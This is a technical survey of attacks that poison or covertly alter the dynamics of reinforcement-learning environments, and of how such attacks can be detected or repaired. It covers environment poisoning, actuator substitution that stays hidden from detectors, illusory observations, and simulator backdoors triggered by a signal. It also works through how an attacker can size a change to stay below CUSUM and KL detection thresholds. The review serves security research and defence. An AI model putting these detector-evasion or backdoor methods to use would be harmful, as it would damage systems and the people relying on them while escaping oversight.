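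At the end of training in the hilly grid, the attack's success rate was 95%, compared with 85% and 40% for two attacks on rewards. In the two-goal version it was 94%. Attacks practised on one learning algorithm also worked on others. Their success rate passed 80% within 3,000 steps for every pairing of Q-learning, SARSA and Monte Carlo learning, which updates its estimates only at the end of an episode. Practising on Q-learning worked best, perhaps because the attacker learns more from a victim that explores more.

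Transfer between algorithms makes sense, because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm mainly affects how quickly the agent finds it. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's policy either. When the attacker had to infer the policy from the victim's movements, the attack took longer but was eventually just as successful.

A "minimal" change to the environment here means the smallest one the attacker could find that served its purpose, which can still be very large. In the two-goal grid, the attacker raised the probability of staying in place after certain actions by 0.793.

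### Unknown environments

The 2021 attacker still needed the nominal kernel to calculate its cost. *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) removed this requirement. Its attacker can change physical parameters and observe the victim, but knows neither the victim's learning algorithm nor how the parameters affect the dynamics.

A neural network, the encoder, compresses each recorded run into a short list of numbers z. Two other networks use z to predict the victim's actions and the next states, which forces z to carry information about both the policy and the environment. The attacker also encodes examples of the desired behaviour in the original environment as z†. Its cost is

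(1 − ω)( 1 − cosine similarity of z and z† ) + ω( change in parameters / largest allowed change )

where ω sets the weight on keeping the environment close to the original.

In the hilly grid, this attack did about as well as the earlier one that used knowledge of the kernel. But when it reached full success, the parameters had still moved far from their original values, by 54% with ω = 0 and 40% with ω = 0.5, apparently as a share of the largest change allowed. A higher ω made the attack harder to learn. The attacker needed about 300 training episodes with ω = 0.1 and about 800 with ω = 0.5.

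Xu and colleagues also attacked agents learning LunarLander, a simulation in which a spaceship must land between two flags. The attacker controlled the strength and direction of the wind, which it could change every 80 episodes. It wanted the ship to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps without landing. A DQN victim matched this target behaviour almost completely within two rounds of changes, and a PPO victim was more than 90% similar to it within three. Victims that used vanilla policy gradient, a simpler method, took ten rounds. The DQN and PPO agents kept hovering when they returned to the original environment, so the attack had changed the policies they learned.

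However, the similarity score comes from the attacker's own encoder, so it may miss differences that the encoder ignores. A count of how often the ship failed to land would have been easier to interpret.

"Unknown" also needs qualifying, because the attacker has to practise before the real attack. Each of its training episodes starts with the environment restored and a victim that has not yet learned the target behaviour. Learning the attack for the hilly grid took about 23 hours on a graphics card, and carrying it out took 30 seconds. An attacker with access to a copy of the victim's simulator could practise this way, but someone who can interfere only once with a real robot could not.

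### Changing the records instead of the environment

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, propose an attack that needs no rehearsal. The attacker intercepts the records of what happened in each step before the learner receives them. With probability η(s,a), it replaces the recorded next state with one drawn at random from all the states that could have followed. The learner then sees data from the kernel

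P̂(s′|s,a) = (1 − η(s,a))P(s′|s,a) + η(s,a)/n(s,a)

for each of the n(s,a) possible next states. The attacker doesn't need to know P, only which transitions are possible.

Replacing about 1.15% of the robot's recorded outcomes for fast steps would raise the apparent risk of a fall to 0.0067 and make slow walking look best. The floor stays dry, as in the earlier example of altered training records. An attacker who can alter these records could also corrupt a learned model of the dynamics, as *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes.

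The attacker has little control over which next states become more likely, because the replacement is equally likely to be any possible next state. Li and colleagues therefore let the attacker change the recorded rewards as well. As new data arrive, the attacker adjusts the false rewards and the values of η by gradient descent. It tries to change both as little as possible while making each target action appear better than the alternatives by a fixed gap.

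Li and colleagues tested the attack five times on a Q-learning agent in one small maze. The agent normally turned right in the first cell, but the attacker wanted it to go down, through cells with a penalty of 5 points. The agent learned to do so, and its value estimates for the two actions differed by the intended 1 point. The setting was favourable because the agent received a record for every state and action in each round and never had to explore. The attacker also raised the reward for going down and lowered the reward for turning right, so the result doesn't show what false transitions could have achieved alone. They have not proved that the method converges and leave that to future work.

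### How much access and knowledge the attacks require

| Attack | Knowledge required | What the attacker changes | Most complex test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues | Nominal kernel and rewards | Any transition probability or reward | Nine states |
| Xu and colleagues, 2021 | Nominal kernel | Height of the ground | Small grid worlds |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | The victim's movements and examples of the target behaviour | Height of the ground, or wind | LunarLander |
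| Li and colleagues | Which transitions are possible | Recorded next states and rewards | One maze |

Later attacks need less knowledge, but every attacker in the table needs sustained access to the victim's training or to the model it plans with. In his doctoral thesis, *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu (2023) argues that outsiders can reach physical parameters more easily than an agent's rewards or memory. That is plausible for a robot that trains outdoors, but most robots in these studies train in simulators, where friction is a number in a file. An intruder who can edit that file may well be able to edit the reward function too.

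The attacks also rely on the victim not suspecting anything, an assumption that Xu and colleagues state. They acknowledge that some learning methods can identify changes in physical parameters and adapt to them, but they did not test their attack on such methods. An engineer could also compare training data with earlier records, although a statistical test might need a lot of data to detect a small change.

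A victim that keeps learning after training could undo the damage. In 1,000 fast steps, the robot would fall about once on a dry floor, compared with about seven times on the poisoned floor. But it would learn this only if it still sometimes walked fast, which the attack has trained it not to do.

The choice of target matters too. Bector and colleagues point out that the target behaviors in earlier experiments were hardly against the victims' interests. In the grid worlds, the target route was as long as the victim's preferred route, and only the terrain made it less attractive. They also describe the LunarLander target as nearly optimal, which seems overstated, since a ship that never lands has failed its task.

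Bector and colleagues tried a harder target, a route three times as long as the best one. The 2021 attack became much less accurate and seemed to get stuck. Their attack did better by changing how far ahead the attacker plans. It first looks for solutions close to the original environment, then considers more distant ones as its changes accumulate. The evidence against the 2021 attack comes from a single training run because the attack was too slow to repeat. Even so, we can't infer much from the 2021 attack's 95% success rate about how easily an attacker could teach an agent something really harmful.

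### Recovering a poisoned policy

In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023) accept that some attacks will succeed and try to repair the policy before deployment. Their three-stage method doesn't need to detect the attack. It relies on a group of agents whose environments follow the same physics but have different parameters, such as cars on different roads.

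In the preparation stage, a central server builds a shared model of the dynamics while the agents train. The agents do not share their raw data. Each one copies the server's parameters θ, adjusts them using one batch of its own experience, and reports how well the adjusted model predicts a second batch. The server then solves

minimise (1/K) Σᵢ L(second batchᵢ; θᵢ), where θᵢ = θ − β∇L(first batchᵢ; θ)

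Here K is the number of agents, L is the prediction error and β is the size of the adjustment. The aim is a model that can quickly adapt to any of the environments, even if it doesn't fit any of them perfectly at first.

In the diagnosis stage, an agent takes a few steps in the environment where it will work and uses them to adjust the shared model. In the recovery stage, it improves its policy using runs simulated by the adjusted model. An agent that normally plans with a model can instead plan with the adjusted one.

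This can work even if some agents were trained in poisoned environments. A floor that an attacker has made slippery still follows the ordinary laws of friction, so experience on it helps the server learn how slippery floors behave. The poisoned agent's mistake is to act as if the floor where it is deployed were equally slippery, and the diagnosis stage corrects that.

In the hilly grid world, poisoned policies performed well again after two episodes in the new environment. Xu and colleagues tested this with different proportions of poisoned agents. The method also restored policies for balancing a pole on a cart, whether or not the agent planned with a model. These tasks are simple, and the environments differed in only a few parameters.

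Rare events could be harder to diagnose. The robot has a 90% chance of taking 100 fast steps on the dry floor without falling, and a 51% chance on the poisoned floor. A short trial would often fail to distinguish the two floors, unless the shared model can detect a slippery floor from smaller signs, such as how far the feet slide.

The method also assumes that the server and its communication with the agents are secure. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack by Ma and colleagues on this kind of system, in which malicious agents manipulate their own local environments and send the server harmful updates that corrupt the shared model. Pooling knowledge helps an agent recover from a local attack, but it also lets an attacker affect the other agents.

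A different defence limits how much any part of the training data can influence the policy. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much changing one record can affect the result of a computation. The aim is a guarantee that holds for every dataset an attacker could produce by changing up to a given number of transitions or whole runs. This approach is suited to defending against attacks that change a small part of a fixed dataset. An attacker who keeps the floor slippery throughout data collection can affect every run in which the robot walks fast, so a useful guarantee would have to cover changes to a large part of the dataset.

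## What stealth means, and how much damage it allows after training

Someone who detects an attack on a trained policy can often stop it. For example, a robot's owner who notices that the floor has become slippery can dry it or switch the robot off. The total damage therefore depends on how much return the agent loses per step and how many steps pass before detection. Researchers describe many attacks as stealthy, but they use the word for at least four different properties.

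### Four meanings of stealth

A stealthy change may be small, as in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, which limited changes in masses and friction to 10%. It may be rare, with the attacker interfering on only a few steps. It may leave ordinary performance unchanged, so that the agent passes routine tests and fails only under some special condition, which is what stealth usually means for behaviour planted in training. Or the attack may be statistically indistinguishable from normal operation, meaning that no test on the available data does much better than guessing.

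An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another, as four changes to the walking robot's world show.

| Change | Small? | Rare? | Ordinary return | Statistically hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast steps cause 1.1 falls per thousand instead of 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.0 falls to 90.2 | For hundreds of thousands of steps |
| Slow steps, which never caused falls, cause one in 10,000 | Yes | Yes | 60 falls to 59.4 | Only until the first fall |
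| The robot always lands on the left foot where it used to land on the right, and both are equally good | No | No | Unchanged | No |
| Every fast step causes a fall while a certain whistle sounds | No | Yes | Unchanged | Only until the whistle sounds |

The first two changes are the same size in total variation distance, 0.0001, but the second is much easier to detect. The robot already falls now and then when it walks fast, so one more fall is weak evidence of a change. If the engineer is sure that slow walking never caused a fall before, a single fall during slow walking proves that something has changed.

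Whether a change counts as small also depends on how one averages it. A shove that always knocks the robot over is a large change on the step where it happens, but a tiny one when averaged over 10,000 steps. If the robot's owner can't see who is pushing, the shove may look like an ordinary fall.

### How evidence accumulates

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the floor is dry, with q = 0.001, or wet, with q = 0.011. The likelihood ratio for a step is the probability of its outcome on the wet floor divided by the probability on the dry floor. Adding up the logarithms gives the total evidence for the wet floor, in nats:

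evidence = Σ ln( P′(s′|s,a) / P(s′|s,a) )

A fall adds ln 11, or 2.40 nats, to the total, and a step without a fall subtracts 0.01. On the wet floor the total rises by an average of 0.0164 nats per fast step, which is the KL divergence between the two floors. On the dry floor it drops by an average of 0.0077. The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that, for choosing between two known possibilities, no test with the same rate of false alarms misses fewer real changes than comparing this total with a threshold.

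Evidence of 4.6 nats makes the data 100 times as likely on the wet floor as on the dry one, because ln 100 is about 4.6. If someone restarts the robot after each fall, the wet floor produces this much evidence in about 280 steps. If q rises only to 0.0011, each step yields about 0.0000048 nats, and the same evidence takes about 950,000 steps. But this change lowers the value of fast walking only from 91.0 to 90.2.

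In practice the engineer doesn't know when the floor might become wet. A long dry period would build up strong evidence for a dry floor, which the later falls would first have to cancel out. The CUSUM method (short for cumulative sum) avoids this by never letting the total go below zero:

Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + evidence from step n )

CUSUM raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of threshold with a noisy signal whose mean shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation at observation 500. The shift is invisible in a plot of the data, but CUSUM detected it 60 observations after it occurred. Halving the threshold would have sped up detection but also caused a false alarm at observation 112.

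If the engineer will accept an average of one false alarm in N steps, setting b = ln N is enough, and the average delay in detecting a change is approximately

delay ≈ ln N / KL(P′‖P)

This is also the shortest delay any method can guarantee in the limit where false alarms become very rare. For one false alarm in 100,000 steps, the threshold is 11.5 nats. At that threshold, CUSUM would need about 700 steps to detect the wet floor, but about 2.4 million to detect the rise to 0.0011.

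### Damage grows with the shift, evidence with its square

The two floors are an instance of a general trade-off. Write the altered distribution of next states as P′ = P + δD, where δ is the size of the shift and D lists how much each next state gains or loses. The entries of D add up to zero. The expected value of the next state changes by

δ Σₛ′ D(s′)V(s′)

so for small shifts the damage is proportional to δ. The evidence per step is

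KL(P′‖P) = Σₛ′ P′(s′) ln( 1 + δD(s′)/P(s′) ) ≈ (δ²/2) Σₛ′ D(s′)²/P(s′)

The evidence per step has no term proportional to the size of the shift, δ, because some states gain the probability that others lose, and these first-order effects cancel. Halving a small shift therefore divides the evidence per step by about four, while only halving the damage per step.

For the robot, the formula gives about 500δ². With δ = 0.0001 this is 0.0000050 nats, close to the exact figure. With δ = 0.01 it gives 0.05, three times the exact figure, because the approximation is accurate only when δ is small compared with the probabilities it changes.

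A weaker attack can do more total damage before detection, provided that the robot stays in use long enough and the attacker is in no hurry. The wet floor causes 2.8 extra falls, on average, in the 280 steps it takes to produce 4.6 nats of evidence. The barely altered floor takes 950,000 steps to produce the same evidence and causes 95 extra falls in that time.

An attacker who knows how long the robot will be in use can make the shift just small enough to keep the total evidence below a chosen limit. With a limit of 4.6 nats over 10,000 steps, the attacker can raise q to about 0.0021, which adds 11 falls to the 10 that would have happened anyway. Over a million steps, the same limit allows a rise to just under 0.0011, which adds about 97 falls to the usual 1,000. Making the deployment a hundred times longer allows roughly ten times as many extra falls, but the loss on each run shrinks from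 8.2 points to 0.8.

The attacker also has to choose the direction of the shift. For a small KL limit ε, the worst kernel lowers the expected value of the next state by about

√( 2ε Var(V) )

where Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value under the nominal dynamics. Natural randomness therefore gives the attacker cover. If the agent's prospects already vary a lot from one step to the next, a slight change in the odds can do substantial harm and still look like bad luck. If every outcome is certain, the variance is zero and any change shows immediately.

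### Average evidence and short runs

The KL divergence also limits what any test can achieve on a short run. The total divergence over n steps is n times the divergence per step, and it follows from Pinsker's inequality that

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √( n KL/2 )

Guessing gives a sum of 1. With the rise to 0.0011, the sum is still at least 0.90 after 4,000 steps, whatever test the engineer uses.

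A large divergence, however, does not guarantee quick detection. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses KL divergence as its measure of stealth, partly because the exact error rates of the best test are hard to compute, but warns that it may not be an appropriate measure over a finite run. For example, the falls during slow walking make the divergence infinite. But at one fall in 10,000 steps, the robot has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without falling, in which case the engineer sees nothing unusual.

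### Attacks on the action channel

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) builds this trade-off into an attack. The attacker watches the state and replaces the victim's action a with another action ā, which in effect gives the victim a new kernel, P^φ, where φ is the attacker's policy. The victim sees the states and knows which actions it chose, but not which actions the environment received.

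Earlier attacks of this kind limited the distance between a and ā. Russo and Proutiere argue that this does not make an attack stealthy, because it takes no account of how the victim looks for attacks or how the environment responds to each action. They instead limit the information rate, which is the average evidence per step:

I = average over visited states and chosen actions of KL( P^φ(·|s,a) ‖ P(·|s,a) ) ≤ ε

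The average is over the states that the victim visits while under attack, so an attacker can produce a lot of evidence in a state the victim seldom visits. The detection delay is about ln N / I, so halving the information rate I doubles the time the attack can last.

Finding the most damaging attack under this limit is hard, because the attacker's policy affects both the divergence and how often each state occurs. Russo and Proutiere therefore use an upper bound on I instead. They compute the divergence between the effects of a and ā separately for each replacement, then average the results. With this bound, and a discount factor close to 1, the problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. A second program finds the attack that does a given amount of damage while leaving the least evidence. An engineer could use it to compare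 how easy attacks are to detect under different policies.

The best attack is generally randomized, because the attacker can tune the probability of making a replacement in a given state to bring the evidence exactly to the limit. An attacker who always makes the same replacement in that state can adjust the evidence only in jumps.

They tested the attacks on a warehouse that holds up to 35 items. Each day an agent decides how many items to order, and an average of six customers each want to buy one. A numerical limit on the change to an order is a poor guide to stealth here. If the agent orders five items for an empty warehouse and later finds seven, someone must have changed the order. If it finds only one, demand may have been high. An attacker who wants to avoid certain detection can therefore reduce orders but not increase them, except when the warehouse is already full.

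Russo and Proutiere compared three attacks that did similar damage, averaging the results over 100 simulations. The first could change each order by up to three items, the second was deterministic with a penalty for producing evidence, and the third was the random attack from the linear program. The random attack took roughly three times as long to detect as the one with the three-item limit.

The random attack was limited to 0.21 nats per step, and at that rate it would take about 22 steps to reach 4.6 nats. The deterministic attack produced about 0.56 nats per step and would get there in about eight, so the random attack could last roughly three times as long. Against a detector that knew both kernels, though, even the best attack could do this much damage only briefly. An attacker who wanted to last for months would have to do much less damage per day.

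The second example was a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus random noise. In one dimension, a fixed push that moves the state by a distance m, in noise with standard deviation σ, produces evidence of

m²/(2σ²)

per step. A push of a tenth of the noise level produces 0.005 nats, so 4.6 nats take 920 steps. Russo and Proutiere proved that a random push drawn from a normal distribution does better than any fixed push, when the attacker weighs damage against evidence. The best random push has the same average as the best fixed one, with added noise that scales with the system's own. There is a limit to how heavily the attacker can weight damage. Beyond it, the best attack is to make the system unstable, and no attack that does so can stay hidden.

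These calculations assume that the victim computes its rewards from the states it sees and the actions it chose. If the environment instead supplies rewards that depend on the action it actually received, those rewards add to the evidence of an attack that the states provide. If the rewards are not random, a single unexpected one can reveal the attack.

### Harm that can stay undetected for ever

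In the warehouse, any damaging attack leaves some evidence, so the victim will eventually notice. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines when an attacker can do harm and never be detected. The attacker controls the actuator, the part of a machine that carries out commands. At each step the controller sends an action chosen by its policy π, but the actuator may execute a different action. The detector uses only the sequence of states, and the controller learns the average reward only at the end.

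The answer depends on the transition matrix, the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under a policy:

T(s,s′) = Σₐ π(a|s)P(s′|s,a)

If the actuator's behaviour leaves this matrix unchanged, the states contain no evidence of the attack, and the harm can continue forever. If it changes any entry, the observed transition frequencies will eventually settle at different values, and the controller is certain to detect the attack given unlimited time. This holds for environments with finitely many states in which every policy keeps returning to the same set of states.

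In their simplest example, two actions lead to each next state with the same probabilities, but one earns 5 points and the other 4. The actuator can replace the better action with the worse one every time. More complicated replacements also work. Suppose a pump has three settings:

| Setting | Probability that the tank is full next | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 4 |
| High | 0.8 | 5 |

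If the controller always selects medium, the actuator can instead apply low or high at random with equal probability. The tank is still full half the time, but the average reward drops from 4 to 3. If the controller always selects high, the actuator can't make a stealthy substitution, because no mixture of the other settings fills the tank as often.

A linear program finds the most damaging replacement. Let Δ(a) be the change in the probability of executing action a in state s. The actuator solves

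minimise Σₐ Δ(a)r(s,a) subject to Σₐ Δ(a)P(s′|s,a) = 0 for every next state s′

while keeping every action's probability between 0 and 1. Ordinarily, an attacker has to plan ahead, since an action affects which states come later. Here the constraint keeps the transition matrix fixed, so the agent spends the same share of its time in each state as before. Only the immediate rewards can change, and the actuator can treat each state separately. Both the reward and the constraints are simple weighted sums of the changes Δ(a), which is what makes the program linear.

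If the next-state distributions of the available actions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, the only solution is to change nothing. An environment with more actions than states cannot meet this condition. Even in such an environment, the actuator can change nothing under some policies, such as always setting the pump to high.

An attacker can stay hidden longer when the detector observes little, as the walking robot shows. Suppose the actuator replaces every fast step with a slow one, and the detector observes only whether the robot is upright. The value drops by 31 points, from 91.0 to 60. The only evidence of the change is that the robot has stopped falling. This provides 0.0010 nats per step, so 4.6 nats take about 4,600 steps. The wet floor did only somewhat more harm, 43.1 points, but was detectable in 280 steps. A detector that measured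 the robot's speed would detect the slower gait almost at once.

The guarantee of permanent stealth also depends on the detector ignoring the controller's commands. If the controller chooses between low and high by tossing a coin, an actuator that always uses medium leaves the sequence of states statistically unchanged. But the tank is no longer full more often after a command for high than after one for low. A detector with a log of the commands, like the one Russo and Proutiere assume, would detect this. The log makes no difference if the controller always sends the same command in a given state.

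An actuator that risks detection can do more harm. Santi and colleagues calculated that when the controller knows which attack to look for and holds its false-alarm rate fixed, the probability of missing the attack shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate equal to the average KL divergence from the normal transition probabilities to the altered ones. They suggest that designers may do better to choose a policy with a slightly lower return if similar policies, which an actuator could substitute with little risk of detection, also earn reasonable returns.

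### False observations that look normal

The illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues falsify the victim's observations but don't change the true dynamics. The experiments therefore test how well detectors and people recognise false dynamics, but they don't show that a real change in the dynamics could escape detection.

The definition limits the KL divergence between two distributions of the victim's observations and actions over a whole run, ρ without the attack and ρ_attack with it. The attack must satisfy KL(ρ‖ρ_attack) ≤ ε. If ε = 0, the attack is "perfect", and no test on these data can do better than guessing.

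A perfect attack exploits symmetry in a task's starting states. In CartPole, for instance, the pole is as likely to start leaning left as right. The attacker shows the victim the mirror image of the true starting state, then the observations that the nominal dynamics would produce from there in response to the victim's actions. The victim therefore balances a simulated pole while the real one falls over. The attacker must know the transition kernel and control every observation.

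For tasks without a convenient symmetry, the attacker can learn an approximate version by reinforcement learning. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained such attackers against PPO victims and compared them with a conventional attack that had the same limit on the size of each false observation but no other constraint. The detector learned from undisturbed runs to predict the next observation, and a CUSUM rule, set to flag about 3% of normal runs, turned its errors into alarms. The table gives the victim's return and, in brackets, the share of runs flagged.

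| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector still caught the conventional attack in 76% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, when the attack's size limit was cut to a quarter. Requiring perfect stealth limited the damage much more on some tasks than on others. Perfectly stealthy attacks reduced the return by 94% on CartPole but by only 29% on Hopper.

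The detection rates for the learned attacks are weaker evidence of how other detectors would perform. Training penalized the attacker for the squared difference between each false observation and the one the nominal dynamics predicted, which is close to what the detector measures. Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the attack's limit to the detector's sensitivity on each task. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the attacked runs but 3.1% of normal ones, so the false observations may have been more predictable than real ones. A detector that also looked for suspiciously regular data might have caught the attack.

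In a study from the same paper, ten graduate-level students who did not know its purpose watched a normal video of CartPole and one of Pendulum, then judged whether the system in each of 42 short clips was the same as in the videos. They called 34% of normal clips suspicious, compared with 32% of clips under the learned illusory attack and more than 80% under each of two conventional attacks. With only ten participants, and CartPole clips only ten frames long, the study does not rule out that people would notice the illusory attack if they watched for longer.

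### What a detector needs to know

An engineer needs both the nominal kernel and the altered one to compute the likelihood ratio, but rarely knows either exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) points out that the speed of detection also depends on the agent's policy, and defines the best policy for detection as the one that reveals a change fastest. A robot that always walks slowly, for example, gathers no evidence about fast walking. When the kernels are unknown, the paper's method instead monitors rewards and raises an alarm if they stay too far below their usual average.

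If the engineer knows only the nominal kernel, they can estimate the altered kernel from recent data and use the estimate in the likelihood ratio. *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (2022) notes that this works when there are finitely many states or when a few parameters describe the kernel, but not for continuous states in general. The engineer can instead measure the divergence of the observed transition frequencies from the nominal ones and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold η. Santi and colleagues proved that, in the limit of long runs, this is the best possible test for detecting an unknown attack when false alarms must become rarer at a given exponential rate.

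With a threshold of η = 0.001 nats, the chance of a false alarm after 10,000 steps is very small, but an attacker can raise the risk of a fall to about 0.0027 and stay under the threshold indefinitely. That lowers the value of fast walking by 12 points. The engineer can lower the threshold as data accumulate, but the attack continues in the meantime.

Uncertainty about the nominal kernel is worse, because more data from the altered environment can't remove it. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) studies the case where the engineer knows only that the normal distribution belongs to some set. The evidence per observation is then the divergence from the nearest member of the set:

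I = min over P in the set of KL(P′‖P)

Suppose the engineer knows only that the dry floor's q is somewhere between 0.0005 and 0.002. The wet floor now produces 0.0098 nats of evidence per step instead of 0.0164, so collecting 4.6 nats takes 470 steps instead of 280. More seriously, an attacker can raise q from 0.001 to 0.002, which lowers the value by 7.5 points, without producing any evidence, however long the engineer watches. Narrowing the range takes a lot of clean data. Even after 100,000 steps on a floor known to be dry, an estimate of q has a standard error of about 10%, as large as the rise from 0.001 to 0.0011.

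Detectors for more complex tasks have to learn the normal dynamics from examples. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, each fitted to 30 normal runs. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a step from a changed run as more anomalous than one from a normal run, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detector for each change scored as follows.

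| Change | Best score |
|---|---|
| Noise added to the sensors | 0.999 |
| Every movement multiplied by a constant | 0.927 |
| The same multiplication, introduced gradually over 200 steps | 0.869 |
| The same multiplication, but only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

Changes to the dynamics were harder to detect than sensor noise, and hardest when they affected only one action. The score for that single-action case probably understates what a detector could achieve, because it includes every step after the change begins, even those when the main engine was off. It is also based on individual steps, whereas CUSUM would combine evidence across them.

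A large prediction error is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the dynamics have changed or only that the detector's model is poor in that situation. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors in six environments and found that eight of them falsely detected a change in runs where there was none. The detectors' scores tended to drift during a normal run, so later steps looked abnormal beside earlier ones. Comparing each step with the same moment in a normal run removes this error. In the earlier LunarLander study, this correction reduced one detector's score from 0.90 to 0.54.

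The detector that Mittag and colleagues developed improved more from averaging its score over 20 steps instead of using a single step (a gain of 0.040) than from including the agent's action (a gain of 0.010). In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that a detector using only two simple statistics, the average over a run and its similarity to the training data, matched or beat much more complex detectors on standard tests.

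That success may be partly due to crude standard tests. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier tests used either independent random noise or constant changes, such as stronger or weaker gravity. Leading detectors failed when the disturbances were correlated over time. None of these tests included an attacker who chose the change in dynamics to evade the detector, so they likely overstate how well a learned detector would do against such an attacker.

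## Hidden changes in simulators and learned world models

Engineers often train agents in simulators that outsiders wrote, or on rented computers, so an attacker who supplies the simulator does not have to break into the training run. Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the engineer's own code computes the reward. The supplier of such a simulator controls the transition kernel but may be unable to read or change the rewards.

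*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls only the transition kernel can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Earlier backdoor attacks relied on altering rewards, which engineers can check fairly easily because each is a single number. Strange states are harder to spot because domain randomisation already fills simulators with random disturbances, and engineers may run thousands of simulated robots at once, so nobody watches most of what happens.

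### Making one response pay best

Suppose the supplier wants the walking robot to stand still whenever it hears a whistle. The simulator occasionally presents the whistle during training. If the robot stands still, the run continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator makes it move at random for a while. The simulator doesn't alter the reward function, but a robot that moves at random earns less, so standing still becomes the best response to the whistle. The supplier doesn't need to know the engineer's task. After deployment, stopping at a whistle could be dangerous, for example if the robot is crossing a road.

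The attack, called Daze, leaves gravity and friction alone. It is still a dynamics attack, because it replaces the agent's actions.

It relies on the assumption that random behaviour is worse than what the agent would otherwise do. For a sensible policy π, this means that in every state

V_π(s) > average of Q_π(s,a) over randomly chosen actions a

where Q_π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a once and then following π. The assumption holds for the upright robot with its two gaits, but only just. One random choice between walking fast and walking slowly costs about 0.16 points out of 91.0. A robot that controls every joint has far more to lose from random movements.

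Rathbun and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator always gives the response the attacker wants when the signal appears, and is also optimal in the unaltered environment when the signal is absent. High scores in ordinary tests are therefore no evidence of clean training, because a policy trained under a successful attack also scores well.

The theorems cover only optimal policies, which neural networks rarely learn. In theory, any punishment, however small, is enough to produce the intended response, but a loss of 0.16 points may be too small to affect learning, given the ordinary variation in returns. In tests on the simulated Hopper robot, agents gave the intended response only 25% to 40% of the time under the mildest punishment, compared with 86% to 98% under the harshest.

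### Results in games and on robots

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO agents in four Atari games, three control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and two tasks that they later moved to real robots. The table gives simulation results for six of the nine tasks, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Wanted response when signal present | Return without signal, attacked agent | Return, cleanly trained agent |
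|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert (Atari) | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Wheeled robot at a crossing | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Robot carrying a ball on a plate | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

The differences in return are about as large as the variation between training runs, so an engineer who looked only at the scores would have little reason to suspect anything. In the Atari games, the attack affected only about half a percent of training steps. It also worked on TD3 and DQN agents, though less reliably on DQN in Breakout.

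The MuJoCo results are the least realistic, because the signal was an extra number added to the agent's inputs. On the physical robots, the signal was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging in view of a depth camera. The wheeled robot normally waited for another robot to cross, but drove into it when the foam was there. The other backdoored robot spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The evidence is videos and, for each task, speeds recorded in one run with the signal and one without it. It shows that a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to hardware, but not how often.

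### A policy built to fail under disturbance

In Daze, the dynamics return to normal after training and the signal is something the agent observes. Wei, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, study an attacker who supplies a finished policy π† and disturbs the dynamics later, when the victim is using it. The attacker chooses the policy and the disturbances together, to maximise the attacker's own return, subject to two limits:

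R(π†, P) ≥ (1 − ε) × the best possible return under P

|P′(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| ≤ d for every transition

The first limit lets the policy pass ordinary tests, and the second keeps each disturbance small. Wei and colleagues treat this as a constrained game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses when to disturb the environment. Both players work for the attacker, who needs only a simulator that produces runs on request, not the kernel itself.

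The test used a robot on a six-by-six grid with rewards and traps. The robot moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. The attacker could raise each slip probability to 0.3 or lower it to zero. With ε = 0.2, the policy was worth 13.49 under normal dynamics and 1.27 under attack. With ε = 0, which required the policy to be optimal under normal dynamics, it was worth 7.67 under attack. The planted weakness therefore made the attack much more damaging, but disturbances alone could considerably reduce the value of a policy that was optimal under normal dynamics.

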